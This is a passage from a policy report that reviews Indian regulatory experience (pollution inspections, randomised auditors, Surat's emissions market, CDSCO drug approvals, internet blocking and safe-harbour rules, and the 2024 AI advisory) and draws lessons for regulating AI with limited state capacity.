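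When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. These targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Suppose ten of 100 plants are extreme polluters and a board can visit only 20 plants. If it chooses them by lot, it will find two of the ten on average. If officials instead visit the 20 plants they most suspect, and these include six of the ten, they find three times as many with the same staff. With perfect information, they would need only ten visits to find all ten. The value of discretion therefore depends on how much officials know. Duflo and colleagues judged GPCB's information to be poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

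The threefold figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the board tries to reduce pollution as much as it can, which would be a poor description of officials who take bribes to stay away. The 2014 version used a different model and reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that an average inspection cost a plant about $1,340 in penalties and new equipment in the extra-visit group, compared with $2,650 in the comparison group.

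The finding is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because it concerns the choice of whom to inspect. It is little evidence for letting officials decide whether a proven violation has consequences, and the Surat market gives some reason to think they should have less freedom in that decision.

Officials may not need discretion to target inspections well. According to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on American workplace inspections, the national safety agency could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects by using a statistical model to select them. Selection by formula is less open to bribery than selection by an officer, but it needs good past data, which India's regulators often lack.

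In the Coldrif case, the trial suggests that meeting Tamil Nadu's inspection target would have done little by itself. But Gujarat's inspectors already concentrated on the dirtiest plants, and the trial's extra visits were added to those. If Tamil Nadu's inspectors really had not visited Sresan in 14 years, a first visit to a factory with 364 violations would probably have achieved far more than an average extra visit in Gujarat.

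### Who picks and pays the auditor

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court tried to make up for weak inspections by requiring the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. A private audit firm was supposed to visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to GPCB. The court foresaw the risk of collusion, so it required auditors to hold technical degrees and renew their certificates every two years. It also barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, but it still let each plant choose and pay its auditor.

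Plants could therefore shop around for a lenient auditor, and apparently did, judging by the prices. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about ₹40,000. Plants reported paying ₹24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for ₹10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings. GPCB assumed the audits were worthless and barely looked at them. Industry then went to court to have the scheme scrapped because GPCB was ignoring the reports, but lost.

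The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat and ran alongside the inspection trial. For about half of them, the economists and GPCB changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat ₹45,000.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
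- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received ₹52,500 per audit and the least accurate quarter ₹35,000.

Late in the second year, the same engineers quietly repeated readings at plants under the old system. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would not attract attention. Auditors had reported only 7% of plants as violators, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary of the study by the International Growth Centre, a research body.

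Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6%. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Gujarat's existing auditors could measure pollution accurately when they had an incentive to report honestly, so the state did not need to find more honest or better-trained ones.

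Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop relative to how widely readings vary between plants. The drop came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear closure. The economists presume that plants cut pollution because they expected GPCB to receive accurate reports. That seems likely, but it is an inference. After the first year, GPCB received only a summary of the auditors' accuracy, without the details it would have needed to punish particular plants.

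The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Dropping any of them would be risky. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Even with back-checks, auditors who were not randomly assigned to plants would have a reason to please those that might rehire them. Separate, non-randomized evidence suggests that the second-year bonuses improved accuracy further.

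A government adopting the reform would have to deal with two weaknesses. Research money financed the central fund, so a permanent scheme would need a levy on the plants to cover audit fees of nearly twice the going rate and the cost of the back-checks. Each year, about 30% of plants in the new system also submitted no audit, even though the penalty was closure.

### The emissions market in Surat

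The third study replaced spot checks altogether. Under the ordinary rules, a plant must install pollution-control equipment and keep the concentration of particles in its smoke below a limit. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, found pollution-control equipment at every plant they surveyed in Surat, yet about 30% of plants exceeded the concentration limit. Inspectors can easily see whether equipment is installed, but running it costs money every day, and nobody was monitoring the plants daily.

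GPCB ordered 318 large coal-burning plants in and around the city to fit devices that continuously measure particles in the chimney. It placed 162 randomly chosen plants in a new pollution market and kept the other 156 under the old rules.

GPCB capped the total particle emissions of the plants in the market, at first at 280 tonnes a month and later at 170. It divided the cap into one-kilogram permits, gave 80% of them to the plants free, according to the size of their boilers, and auctioned the rest. The plants then traded permits. After each period of four to six weeks, every plant had a week to buy any permits it still needed to cover the emissions its monitor had recorded.

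Trading lowers costs because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. The economists describe two real plants under false names. If both had to emit 1,090 kg, cutting one more kilogram would cost "Surat Polyfilm" about ₹6 and "Mahadev Textiles" about ₹14. At a permit price of ₹11.25, Surat Polyfilm does better by cutting its emissions to 366 kg and selling its spare permits. Mahadev Textiles saves money by buying permits and emitting 1,814 kg, so total emissions stay the same.

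The penalties were unusual for India. Each plant paid a deposit in advance, ₹200,000 in most cases. If a plant ended a period without enough permits to cover its emissions, GPCB deducted ₹200 for every missing kilogram, twice the maximum permit price, and the plant had to top up the deposit. Officials did not have to decide how serious the breach was or persuade a court to act. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kg with permits for 1,456 kg. Its fine was (4,716 − 1,456) × ₹200 = ₹652,000, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. The plant had never paid its deposit, so GPCB also closed it for two weeks until it did.

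Few plants broke the rule after that, and over ten periods plants held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market began, only 66% of the same plants had met the old limit. These figures measure compliance with different rules, and a plant could meet the new one by buying permits and polluting more, so the effect on emissions is a better test. Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than the comparison group, depending on how the economists filled gaps in the monitoring data. Better enforcement explains only part of the reduction, because the cap also turned out to be stricter than the old limits and GPCB then tightened it.

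The market lowered the cost of running pollution controls by an estimated 11% for any given level of emissions. This estimate excludes the monitoring system, which cost about $5,000 per plant each year, much more than a typical plant saved. The health benefits to Surat's seven million people make that expense easier to justify. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all the city's eligible plants would bring benefits worth at least 25 times its costs, even when counting only longer lives as a benefit.

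Officials did use discretion once, on a large scale. When the market reopened after the Covid lockdown in 2020, many plants were still shut, but the system was assigning them high emissions because their monitors were sending no data. The plants petitioned GPCB, which gave them extra permits. Without these permits, 37 plants would have been in breach and the overall compliance rate would have been 97%. The decision was reasonable, since an automatic rule still needs someone to correct it when it produces absurd results, but firms learn from each correction that petitions can work.

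### Information needs legal force

GPCB learned more about its plants in all three studies, but only some of that knowledge changed anything. The clearest evidence comes from an earlier randomised trial, also reported by Greenstone and colleagues, in which the chimney monitors alone had no effect on emissions. GPCB could see from its office that a plant was breaking the limit, but it could legally impose a penalty only on the basis of samples that an official had collected in person. The same monitors worked in the market because its rules based what each plant owed directly on the readings.

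The rules also required GPCB to replace a plant's missing readings with assumed emissions, which grew more punitive as the gaps grew longer. An unplugged monitor therefore cost its owner money, and plants in the market reported more reliably than plants outside it.

The economists proposed emissions trading to Indian regulators in 2010, a national panel wrote technical standards for the monitors in 2013, and trading began in 2019. The economists helped write the rules and sat on the committee that oversaw the market, which is more help than most state boards will get. GPCB has since brought in the comparison plants and opened a second market in Ahmedabad, and Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide. Mongabay-India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) warns that weak pollution boards could make the scheme hard to copy in other states. Pallavi Pant,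 an air-quality scientist at the Health Effects Institute in the United States, similarly told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that departments in poorer countries may lack the money, expertise or staff. Gujarat's board was short of staff too, so the results show what a fairly ordinary regulator can do with a good design and a decade of expert support.

### How far the results carry over to AI

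Trading is the part of the Surat scheme that applies least well to AI. The plants are close together and their dust spreads across the city, so a kilogram from one chimney does about as much harm as a kilogram from another. GPCB can therefore let one plant emit more when another emits less. AI errors have no common unit, so a regulator could not set a sensible cap on their total, and a bank that wrongly rejects fewer loan applicants does not make up for a hospital whose model recommends the wrong dose.

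The automatic penalty would be much easier for AI regulators to borrow than the market, because it does not depend on trading. It suits any breach that an official can count, such as a late accident report or a week of missing records from a system that screens loans. Regulators could also borrow the treatment of missing data, so that a deployer that loses its records faces the same consequence as one whose records show a fault. Otherwise, losing them is the safer choice. Such rules do not ensure that companies comply in substance. Every plant in Surat had bought its equipment, but many did not run it properly. Similarly, a fine for late reports will make companies file on time, but a company that wants to hide something can file an empty report.

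Auditors would have the same conflict of interest if AI companies chose and paid them. The back-check may not carry over to AI, however. It worked in Gujarat because two honest engineers who sample the same chimney get similar results. An AI regulator could back-check a narrow measurement, such as a loan model's error rate, provided the company kept the version that the auditor tested. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a general-purpose model is "safe", and paying them to match each other would reward them for guessing the common opinion.

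Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its experiment and 34 in the second, and more volunteered than it could use. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model in depth. An importing state could assign them at random, but each might already work for the developer elsewhere.

Targeted inspection is worth copying only once a regulator has records on the organisations it inspects. GPCB chose its visits well because it had years of pollution readings and complaints about each plant. A new AI regulator would have no such records on the thousands of banks, hospitals and government offices that use AI models, so its staff's first choices might be hardly better than random selection. It would have little need to target inspections among the few companies that develop frontier models, because it could examine all of them.

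That small number makes it almost impossible to test rules for developers the way Gujarat tested its own rules. Even with 960 plants, the inspection trial could barely detect a four-point change in compliance. Suppose a regulator tried a new rule on three of six developers, chosen at random. Even if those three outperformed all the others, the best possible result, luck alone would produce that outcome one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. A more mixed result would prove nothing. Rules for developers will have to rest on weaker evidence, such as case studies and comparisons between countries.

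Enough organisations deploy AI for a regulator to run proper trials. In *The Solvable Challenge of Air Pollution in India*, Greenstone, Harish and colleagues (2022) recommend that regulators routinely pilot and evaluate new policies. A new AI regulator could do this with its first inspections. It could not inspect every hospital and bank in its first year, and it would have little information about which to inspect first. It would therefore lose almost nothing by choosing at random, and after a year it could compare those it had inspected with those still waiting to see whether its inspections had changed anything.

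## Drug approval: waivers, expert opinions and foreign approvals

A company may not sell a new drug in India until CDSCO accepts the evidence that it is safe and works. This requirement should suit a regulator with few staff, because companies must supply the evidence and cannot sell the drug while they wait. But in its 59th report, *The Functioning of the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO)* (2012), the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare found that CDSCO had often approved drugs without the evidence its own rules required.

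### How a new drug reaches the market

A drug is legally new if CDSCO has never approved it. An approved drug also counts as new if a company wants to sell it for another use, in another form or in a new combination, according to CDSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on New Drugs and Clinical Trials*. When the committee investigated, officials had choices to make at nearly every step in the approval process.

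| Step | What the company had to do | What officials could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Submit chemical, animal and foreign trial data | Whether to accept less data for a serious disease |
| Expert opinion | Nothing | Whether to consult anyone, and whom |
| Local trial | Test a foreign drug on at least 100 patients at three or four Indian hospitals | Whether to waive the trial "in the public interest", and which hospitals to accept |
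| Central approval | Answer questions and present the results | Whether the evidence was good enough |
| State licence | Apply to the state where it would make the drug | Whether the factory was fit to make it |

The local trial is a Phase III trial, the last round of testing in patients before approval. Its main purpose in India is to find out whether a foreign drug acts differently in Indian patients.

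For most drugs, central control lasts four years. After that, a state can license other manufacturers without consulting CDSCO, so one bad approval can lead to many companies selling their own versions of a drug. Vaccines and some other products remain "new" permanently, which keeps them under central control.

CDSCO had few people to make these choices. Nine senior officers at its headquarters handled about 20,000 applications of all kinds a year, or roughly nine per officer every working day, on top of 700 parliamentary questions and about 150 court cases. Permanent staff filled only 124 of the agency's 327 sanctioned posts. The health secretary told the committee that doctors did not want to work there. The committee suspected this was partly because they would rank below the agency's head, the Drugs Controller General, who could be a pharmacy graduate with no clinical experience.

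### Missing files and missing trials

The committee asked the health ministry for the records of 42 drugs, which it said it had picked at random from CDSCO's website. The ministry could not find the files on three of them, all antibiotics. One had never been sold in the United States, Canada, Britain or Australia, and the other two were no longer sold abroad. All three were still on sale in India, but without the files nobody could check which uses and doses CDSCO had approved.

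The committee reported these problems among the other 39 drugs:

- 11 had not gone through the required Phase III trial in India.
- Two had gone through trials with only 21 and 46 patients.
- CDSCO had approved 25 without the opinion of a medical expert.
- Four had neither an Indian trial nor an expert opinion.
- 13 did not have permission for sale in the United States, Canada, Britain, the European Union or Australia.

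The committee made at least one mistake by counting the blood pressure drug aliskiren both as having no trial and as having one that was too small. Its sample was less than 2% of the 2,167 drugs that CDSCO approved between January 2001 and November 2010. Even so, if the sample was random, the share of approvals without a required trial was probably between 17% and 44%, which is too high to blame on a few careless officials.

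The same lists suggest that the local trial screened drugs poorly. Of the 13 drugs without permission in those foreign markets, only two were among the 11 that had skipped the Indian trial. One of the others combined the painkiller diclofenac with an enzyme, and no other country had approved it. Its trial had eight sites, six in Pune and two in Mumbai, all run by private practitioners. A lack of foreign approval does not prove that a drug is bad, since the company may never have applied, but drugs that no major foreign regulator had approved were clearly passing Indian trials.

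The ministry reported that CDSCO had approved 31 new drugs without Indian trials between January 2008 and October 2010. The committee found two that the ministry had left out, which brings the total to 33, or about one a month.

### Letters that companies apparently wrote

When CDSCO did consult experts, it often received letters that somebody else seemed to have drafted. Three professors in Delhi, Gulbarga and Kolkata sent word-for-word identical recommendations for clevudine. All three also advised CDSCO, without being asked, to let the company skip the Indian trial. Three psychiatrists in different cities recommended the antipsychotic sertindole in nearly identical words, and all three made the same mistake in the Drugs Controller General's title.

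Four specialists in Delhi, Mumbai, Chandigarh and Secunderabad wrote letters supporting the lung drug pirfenidone between 25 May and 19 June 2010. CDSCO logged all four on 2 July under consecutive numbers, and the committee concluded that an interested party had collected and delivered them. This evidence is weaker than the identical wording, because CDSCO may have logged its post in batches, which would not explain why three psychiatrists all got the same title wrong.

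In one case, in February 2007, a CDSCO official told Themis Medicare to choose the experts itself and deliver their opinions. The company wanted to test a combination of a painkiller and an antispasmodic. CDSCO had no database of experts and no guidelines for selecting them, so an overworked official may have found this convenient. The committee concluded that manufacturers, some CDSCO staff and some experts were colluding. The letters are strong evidence that companies wrote opinions for experts to sign, but they do not show what the experts or officials received in return.

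### The ministry's defence

The ministry replied that the rules allowed the Drugs Controller General to waive trials in the public interest, but conceded that they did not define "public interest". It said that CDSCO used this power for serious diseases, checked whether other countries had approved the drug, consulted specialists, and required companies to monitor patients after the drug went on sale. It added that most of the drugs had already gone through multinational trials covering various ethnic groups.

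The committee checked several of these claims and found that CDSCO had sought expert opinion on only five of the 33 drugs. When the committee asked for the monitoring data on four of them, the ministry could not produce any. Foreign studies of the antibiotic daptomycin, the first drug on the ministry's list, had enrolled 558 patients in the United States, South Africa, Europe, Australia and Israel, with no sign that these patients included India's major ethnic groups.

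The committee thought waivers were meant for emergencies such as a new epidemic. It pointed out that daptomycin had gone on sale abroad more than four years before India approved it, which left ample time for a local trial. But in that time foreign doctors also gained experience with the drug, while Indian patients went without it.

CDSCO would not have learned much about safety from a local trial of the minimum size. If a side effect affects one patient in 100, the chance that no one in a trial of 100 patients has it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a side effect that affects one in 1,000, the chance is about 90%. A small trial can be better at showing whether Indian patients absorb a drug differently, but only if it enrols patients from the relevant ethnic groups. Of 164 trial sites that the committee examined, one was in Guwahati, the main city of India's north-east, whose ethnic groups differ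 from those in most of the country. The committee said that such trials produced no useful data.

On this evidence, skipping a local trial may have left patients only a little less protected. CDSCO's larger failure was also skipping the expert review and monitoring that were supposed to replace the trial.

### The 2013 follow-up

The ministry responded late, mostly with promises. Its first reply came five weeks after the deadline and did not address 19 recommendations, most of them about the worst irregularities. A fuller reply followed in December 2012. In its 66th report, *Action Taken by the Government on the Recommendations/Observations* (April 2013), the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare accepted the ministry's replies on 19 points and rejected them on 46. It was still waiting for replies on four.

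A panel of three senior scientists had meanwhile asked doctors around the country whether India should ever approve a foreign drug without a local trial. The answer was a "conditional Yes". The panel agreed, provided that CDSCO waived trials openly and only in carefully selected cases, and it recommended a fresh review of 38 past waivers.

The government did set up 12 advisory committees of medical experts to examine applications, require their members to declare conflicts of interest, and begin publishing their recommendations online. The parliamentary committee welcomed these changes but wanted binding rules on how trials should cover the country's ethnic groups, because the advisers could ignore non-binding guidance. It was furious about the lack of consequences for individuals. The ministry had promised inquiries into the suspicious letters and had repeatedly assured the committee that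 the Drugs Controller General had been "adequately sensitized".

### What changed in 2019

Six years later, the Government of India issued new rules for human medicines, the *New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules, 2019* (2019), after the Supreme Court had urgently called for them. *Salient features of CT Rules* (2019), a summary from KEM, a Mumbai hospital, lists four objectives: more clinical research in India, predictable and transparent regulation, faster access to new drugs, and less duplication of foreign studies. The list does not include patient safety, although the rules require compensation for people injured in trials.

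CDSCO now has 90 working days to decide on a clinical trial application, or 30 if the drug was discovered in India and the company will make and sell it there. If CDSCO does not respond in time, the company has permission by default. At first this applied only to Indian discoveries, but an amendment in October 2022 extended it to other applications. CDSCO can still later review and stop a trial permitted this way, and an ethics committee must approve the trial at each site.

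Deadlines protect companies from officials who delay applications in the hope of a bribe. But when the regulator is short of staff, letting trials proceed by default when a deadline passes shifts the risk of a backlog from companies to trial volunteers.

The rules also make refusing an application more work than approving it. For example, when a company applies to manufacture a new drug for a trial, the official text published by CDSCO requires written reasons for a rejection but not for an approval. A company can appeal a refusal, but future patients have no comparable way to appeal an approval.

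CDSCO can still relax its data requirements case by case, on grounds that include serious or rare diseases and unmet medical need. These grounds are clearer than "public interest", but they leave officials considerable discretion.

### Relying on foreign regulators

Reliance means that a regulator uses another regulator's assessment in place of its own. The 2019 rules allow it for trials: under rule 101, CDSCO can name countries whose approval of a drug may justify waiving the local trial. An order of 7 August 2024, which ThePrint quotes, named the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and the European Union. Mezher (2024), in *Asia-Pacific Roundup*, lists the five kinds of drug that qualify:

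- drugs for rare diseases, which in India means conditions affecting no more than 500,000 people
- gene and cell therapies
- drugs for use in a pandemic
- drugs for special defence purposes
- drugs that are a significant advance on the current standard treatment

An official can check the first two fairly easily. The last is an open standard that a company can claim to meet for almost any new drug. Another route covers a drug that is already in a global trial with Indian sites when one of the named countries approves it, according to a PTI report in Medical Dialogues.

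The best argument for reliance is that it saves scarce experts' time. Large foreign regulators have already spent more time on these drugs than CDSCO can. Its advisers can then concentrate on drugs that no other major regulator has examined, such as the combinations that make up most of the committee's list of 13. India has since banned large numbers of combination drugs. Reliance would also have screened out some of the worst cases. Of the four drugs that CDSCO approved with neither a trial nor an expert opinion, two had no permission in the major foreign markets, so they could not have qualified for a waiver under the 2024 order. Patients may also get new treatments sooner. The biotechnology industry association ABLE makes this point in *DCGI waives clinical trials for few new drugs from 6 countries* (2024), though its members also save the cost of the trials.

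However, Indian patients may respond differently. The committee cites rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug that reaches far higher blood levels in Asian patients, who need a lower dose to avoid severe muscle damage. A full local trial is a slow way to detect such a difference, and a smaller study of blood levels might be enough for many drugs.

Conditions of use also differ between countries. A foreign regulator may accept a drug's risks because it assumes a doctor will control who takes it. That assumption can fail in India, where shops were selling analgin, a painkiller that can fatally reduce white blood cells, without a prescription.

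CDSCO also has to check exactly what the foreign regulator approved. Letrozole was a breast cancer drug for women past menopause, but in 2007 CDSCO approved it to treat infertility in younger women, after a trial on 55 of them. No other country permitted that use, and India's health ministry later banned it. CDSCO also approved the antidepressant Deanxit, even though Denmark let a company make and export the drug but not sell it in Denmark.

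Foreign regulators also approve drugs that turn out to be dangerous. Large trials revealed the dangers of the diet drug sibutramine and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone only after both were on sale. India would have struggled to discover such dangers itself. A World Bank-funded programme to detect side effects ran there from 2004 to 2008 and reported no new ones. The committee therefore urged CDSCO to act quickly on foreign safety warnings, although it objected to waivers based on foreign approvals. These positions are compatible, because a foreign warning can justify action in India even if a foreign approval is not enough to let a drug in.

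India has been slow to act on such warnings. Other countries banned the diabetes drug phenformin in the 1970s, but it stayed on sale in India until 2003. If CDSCO waives a trial because a foreign regulator approved the drug, it should suspend the drug automatically when that regulator withdraws its approval, unless it can publish a good reason not to.

### Debarment for false data

In August 2026, *Centre empowers State Drug Authorities to debar pharma firms for fake data* (Gopal, 2026) reported that central and state regulators could now bar companies from making further applications if they submit fake or misleading information. Previously, a regulator could reject the application or cancel a licence, but the company could apply again. CDSCO's *Gazette Notifications* dates the final rule to 30 July. Gopal names no company that has been barred.

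Before banning a company, the regulator must send it a show-cause notice, and the company has 30 days to appeal. The October 2025 draft let officials set a ban of any length they "deemed fit", so a company could lobby for a short one. *Health Ministry Drafts Rule to Debar Pharma Applicants* (Roy, 2025) reproduces the draft in full.

The new power may also not cover applications for new human medicines, which matter most here, because it was added to the Drugs Rules of 1945, while the 2019 rules govern those medicines. The 2019 rules already let CDSCO bar a company that breaks them from future clinical trials, but this does not necessarily stop the company from applying to sell other drugs.

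Debarment increases the penalty for deception but does not help officials detect it. The identical letters stayed in CDSCO's files until a parliamentary committee compared them.

### What approval needs in order to work

An approval requirement protects the public only if the regulator can judge the evidence. In 2006 CDSCO approved buclizine, an allergy drug, to stimulate children's appetites. According to the manufacturer's own data sheet, the risks outweighed the benefits for that use. CDSCO had the data sheet in its files, so either nobody competent read it or somebody ignored it.

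Publishing the reasons for each approval would make both failures harder to hide. When the American drug regulator reviewed the dose of the painkiller paracetamol, it convened 37 experts and published their opinions and votes, including a 20–17 vote in favour of banning its combination with narcotics. Outsiders could see how close the vote was and challenge the reasoning. If CDSCO had published its expert letters, any rival company or journalist could have spotted the identical wording. India's advisory committees now publish their recommendations, but a recommendation is of limited use unless the committee explains which evidence persuaded it.

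An approval requirement without competent review and published reasons can be worse than none, because doctors and patients trust an approved product more than they should. A new AI regulator with CDSCO's staffing would face the same danger if it had to approve models before release. It would depend on test results that the developer chose and wrote up, and using foreign evaluations would only partly reduce that dependence. It should not certify a model as safe until it has staff who can find the flaws in a developer's evidence.

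## Discretion in internet, drone and AI rules

CDSCO officials could waive a drug trial "in the public interest" because the law gave them an open standard, a general test, like "drive carefully", that someone must interpret in each case. The alternative is a bright-line rule, like a speed limit, which lets an official establish a breach from simple facts.

### Which kind of law suits a poorer state

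The economist Hans-Bernd Schäfer argued in *Rules versus standards in rich and poor countries* (2006) that poorer states should lean towards precise rules. An official who applies an open standard has to collect many facts and relate them to the purpose of the law, and poorer states have few people trained to do this. Schäfer would put those few at the top to draft rules that less expert officials can apply. This suits India fairly well, if Pritchett is right that its central institutions are capable and its field offices are not.

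His second reason is corruption. An official who takes a bribe to find that a company used "reasonable care" can defend the decision as a matter of judgment, but anyone can see when an official has ignored a clear prohibition. Clear rules also make it cheaper for citizens to sue the state.

Schäfer compares the two kinds of law by their total cost:

Total cost = cost of writing the law + cost of deciding each case × number of cases

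Suppose a bright-line rule costs ₹5 million to write and ₹1,000 to apply in each case, while an open standard costs ₹500,000 to write and ₹10,000 to apply. The two cost the same at 500 cases. For 5,000 hospitals and banks that use AI, the rule would cost ₹10 million and the standard ₹50.5 million. For six frontier developers, the rule would cost about ₹5 million and the standard ₹560,000.

Posner, an American judge, had made a similar case to World Bank readers. He thought a poor country should begin with fairly precise rules instead of spending heavily on better judges, because the growth from those rules could pay for better judges later.

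Schäfer accepts the usual objection that precise rules age quickly. He thinks an open standard may be better where technology changes fast, since officials can reinterpret it without new legislation. Precise rules also encourage evasion. The Surat factories met the rule that inspectors could check most easily by installing pollution equipment, but they left it off. If an AI law applied only to services with more than a million users, a company could split its service in two to avoid it.

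Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments start with broad principles for frontier AI and make them more specific over time. They think regulators are better placed to judge a developer's practices than to write detailed rules about them. They also want regulators and outside experts to monitor closely how developers apply the principles, and they call on governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. A state that imports its AI cannot easily do this monitoring. It would do better to give local deployers bright-line rules and ask foreign developers for a few things it can verify, such as a report within a fixed time.

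Gujarat's pollution board used discretion well when choosing which factories to inspect. The discretion in Indian internet law is riskier because it often covers what the law forbids and whom it binds.

### Blocking orders under section 69A

Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the union government order an intermediary, a service that carries or hosts other people's content, to block material from the public. It may do so to protect India's sovereignty and integrity, defence, state security, friendly relations with foreign states or public order, or to prevent incitement to serious offences connected with these. Officials must record their reasons in writing. If an intermediary disobeys, those responsible can be imprisoned for up to seven years, according to a summary in WILMap's *Information Technology (Procedure and Safeguards for Blocking for Access of Information) Rules*.

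The procedure comes from rules that the government made in 2009, which the Centre for Internet & Society reproduces in full. An ordinary request goes through four steps:

1. A ministry, a state government or an authorised central agency sends MeitY a written request. Members of the public can complain to one of these bodies but not directly to the officer who issues the orders.
2. That officer tries to identify the person or intermediary hosting the material, and gives them at least 48 hours' notice to reply.
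3. A committee examines the request. The officer chairs it, and the other members come from the law, home and information ministries and the government's computer emergency team.
4. MeitY's secretary, its most senior civil servant, approves or refuses the request. The whole process may take no more than seven working days.

In an emergency, the secretary can order a block immediately, without a hearing, and the committee must consider the order within 48 hours. The rules describe an emergency only as a case "for which no delay is acceptable", so the ministry itself decides when to skip the hearing.

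A separate review committee, which the government originally set up to check phone tapping, can cancel a block that falls outside the permitted grounds. It needs to meet only once every two months, so a mistaken order could stand for weeks before anyone reviews it. Officials run every stage, so one part of the government is checking another.

The rules require "strict confidentiality" about requests, complaints and the action officials take on them. They also let the officer notify either the person or the intermediary. If MeitY tells only the platform, the author of a blocked post may never learn why it disappeared, and the platform has little reason to risk prosecution for one user. A high court held in October 2026 that affected users must be notified, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026).

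Even a list of blocked websites is hard to obtain. In June 2025 a citizen asked the telecommunications department for a complete list and copies of the blocking orders. He was still pursuing the request in September 2026, when his case, *Ramu Sriram vs Department Of Telecommunications* (2026), came up for hearing at the Central Information Commission.

Firms can predict the blocking procedure quite well but not what the government will block, because they cannot study past orders to see how officials interpret "public order". Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. A ministry could block its critics while ignoring similar posts by its supporters, and outsiders would have no complete record for comparing the two. They also cannot count mistaken blocking orders the way researchers counted electricity regulators' defeats on appeal.

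The state can block a post within hours, which could matter if a false rumour were starting a riot. It can also block a whole platform, since the Delhi High Court accepted in June 2026 that section 69A allows this, as Saxena (2026) reports in *S.69A IT Act Empowers Centre To Block Entire Intermediary Platform*. A wrong order can now cut off every user of a service, so the case for publishing reasons is stronger than it was in 2009.

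### Conditions on safe harbour

Section 79 of the same act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, a protection known as safe harbour. To keep it, an intermediary must exercise "due diligence" and follow guidelines the union government prescribes. MeitY can therefore add duties by amending its own rules, without a new act of Parliament.

The ministry used this power extensively in the intermediary rules of 2021. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India had to appoint a resident compliance officer and publish monthly reports on complaints. All intermediaries had 36 hours to remove unlawful material after a court order or government notice. In 2022 the ministry amended the rules to create government-appointed panels that hear users' appeals against platforms, and in 2026 it added duties on synthetic content.

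Several of these duties are bright-line rules that suit a small regulator. An official in Delhi can check whether a company has a resident compliance officer or published last month's report without visiting its headquarters in California. The 2021 rules are also public, so firms can plan for them, which they cannot do for secret blocking orders.

The consequences of a breach are harder for platforms to predict than a fixed fine would be. A platform that loses safe harbour can be sued or prosecuted over its users' posts, and it may not learn whether it has lost the protection until a court decides one of those cases. A cautious company will therefore obey legally doubtful demands as well as lawful ones.

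The ministry can also choose which intermediaries the heavier duties cover. It sets the user threshold by notification, and it can order a smaller intermediary to follow the large-platform rules if it sees a material risk of harm. This power has sensible uses, such as regulating a small service that extremists favour. But "material risk" is open-ended, and a ministry could use it to burden one company and spare a rival of the same size.

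Officials have also turned safe harbour into a second way of removing posts. An intermediary can lose its protection under section 79 if it ignores an official notice about unlawful material. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) contrasts these notices with section 69A orders, which require one of the grounds listed in that section. Section 79 itself does not provide for a committee or a hearing. MeitY's rules have required senior officials to approve the notices since late 2025, but officials who want a post removed quickly still have good reason to prefer them to a section 69A request.

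Singh (2026), in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, reports that officials have used the notices against posts by journalists, activists and political parties, with little transparency or legal recourse. Many offices can send them, some through the home ministry's Sahyog portal. In October 2026 a senior official said that MeitY was not issuing takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). If so, the ministry that writes the conditions for safe harbour does not control how the rest of the government uses them. The state can act faster because many offices can send notices at once, but a user who wants to challenge a removal may not know which office to ask.

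### The AI advisory of March 2024

An advisory is a government letter that tells firms what to do but has no clear legal force. MeitY can write one in a day and does not have to lay it before Parliament.

The ministry sent its best-known AI advisory on the evening of Friday, 1 March 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot had recently given a controversial answer to a journalist's question about the prime minister. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) describes the advisory as part of growing pressure on foreign technology companies before the upcoming national election.

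The advisory required intermediaries and platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI models available to Indian users, according to the text quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. They also had to label such models as fallible, warn users through a pop-up, and embed data in AI-generated content to make it traceable. Firms had to comply immediately and report to the ministry on what they had done.

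A firm could not tell from the letter whether it needed permission. Every general-purpose model makes mistakes and is therefore unreliable to some degree, but the letter did not say how much testing was enough. It also gave no application form, no criteria for a decision and no deadline for the ministry to reply. CDSCO's drug approvals had serious faults, but a drug company at least knew what to submit and to whom.

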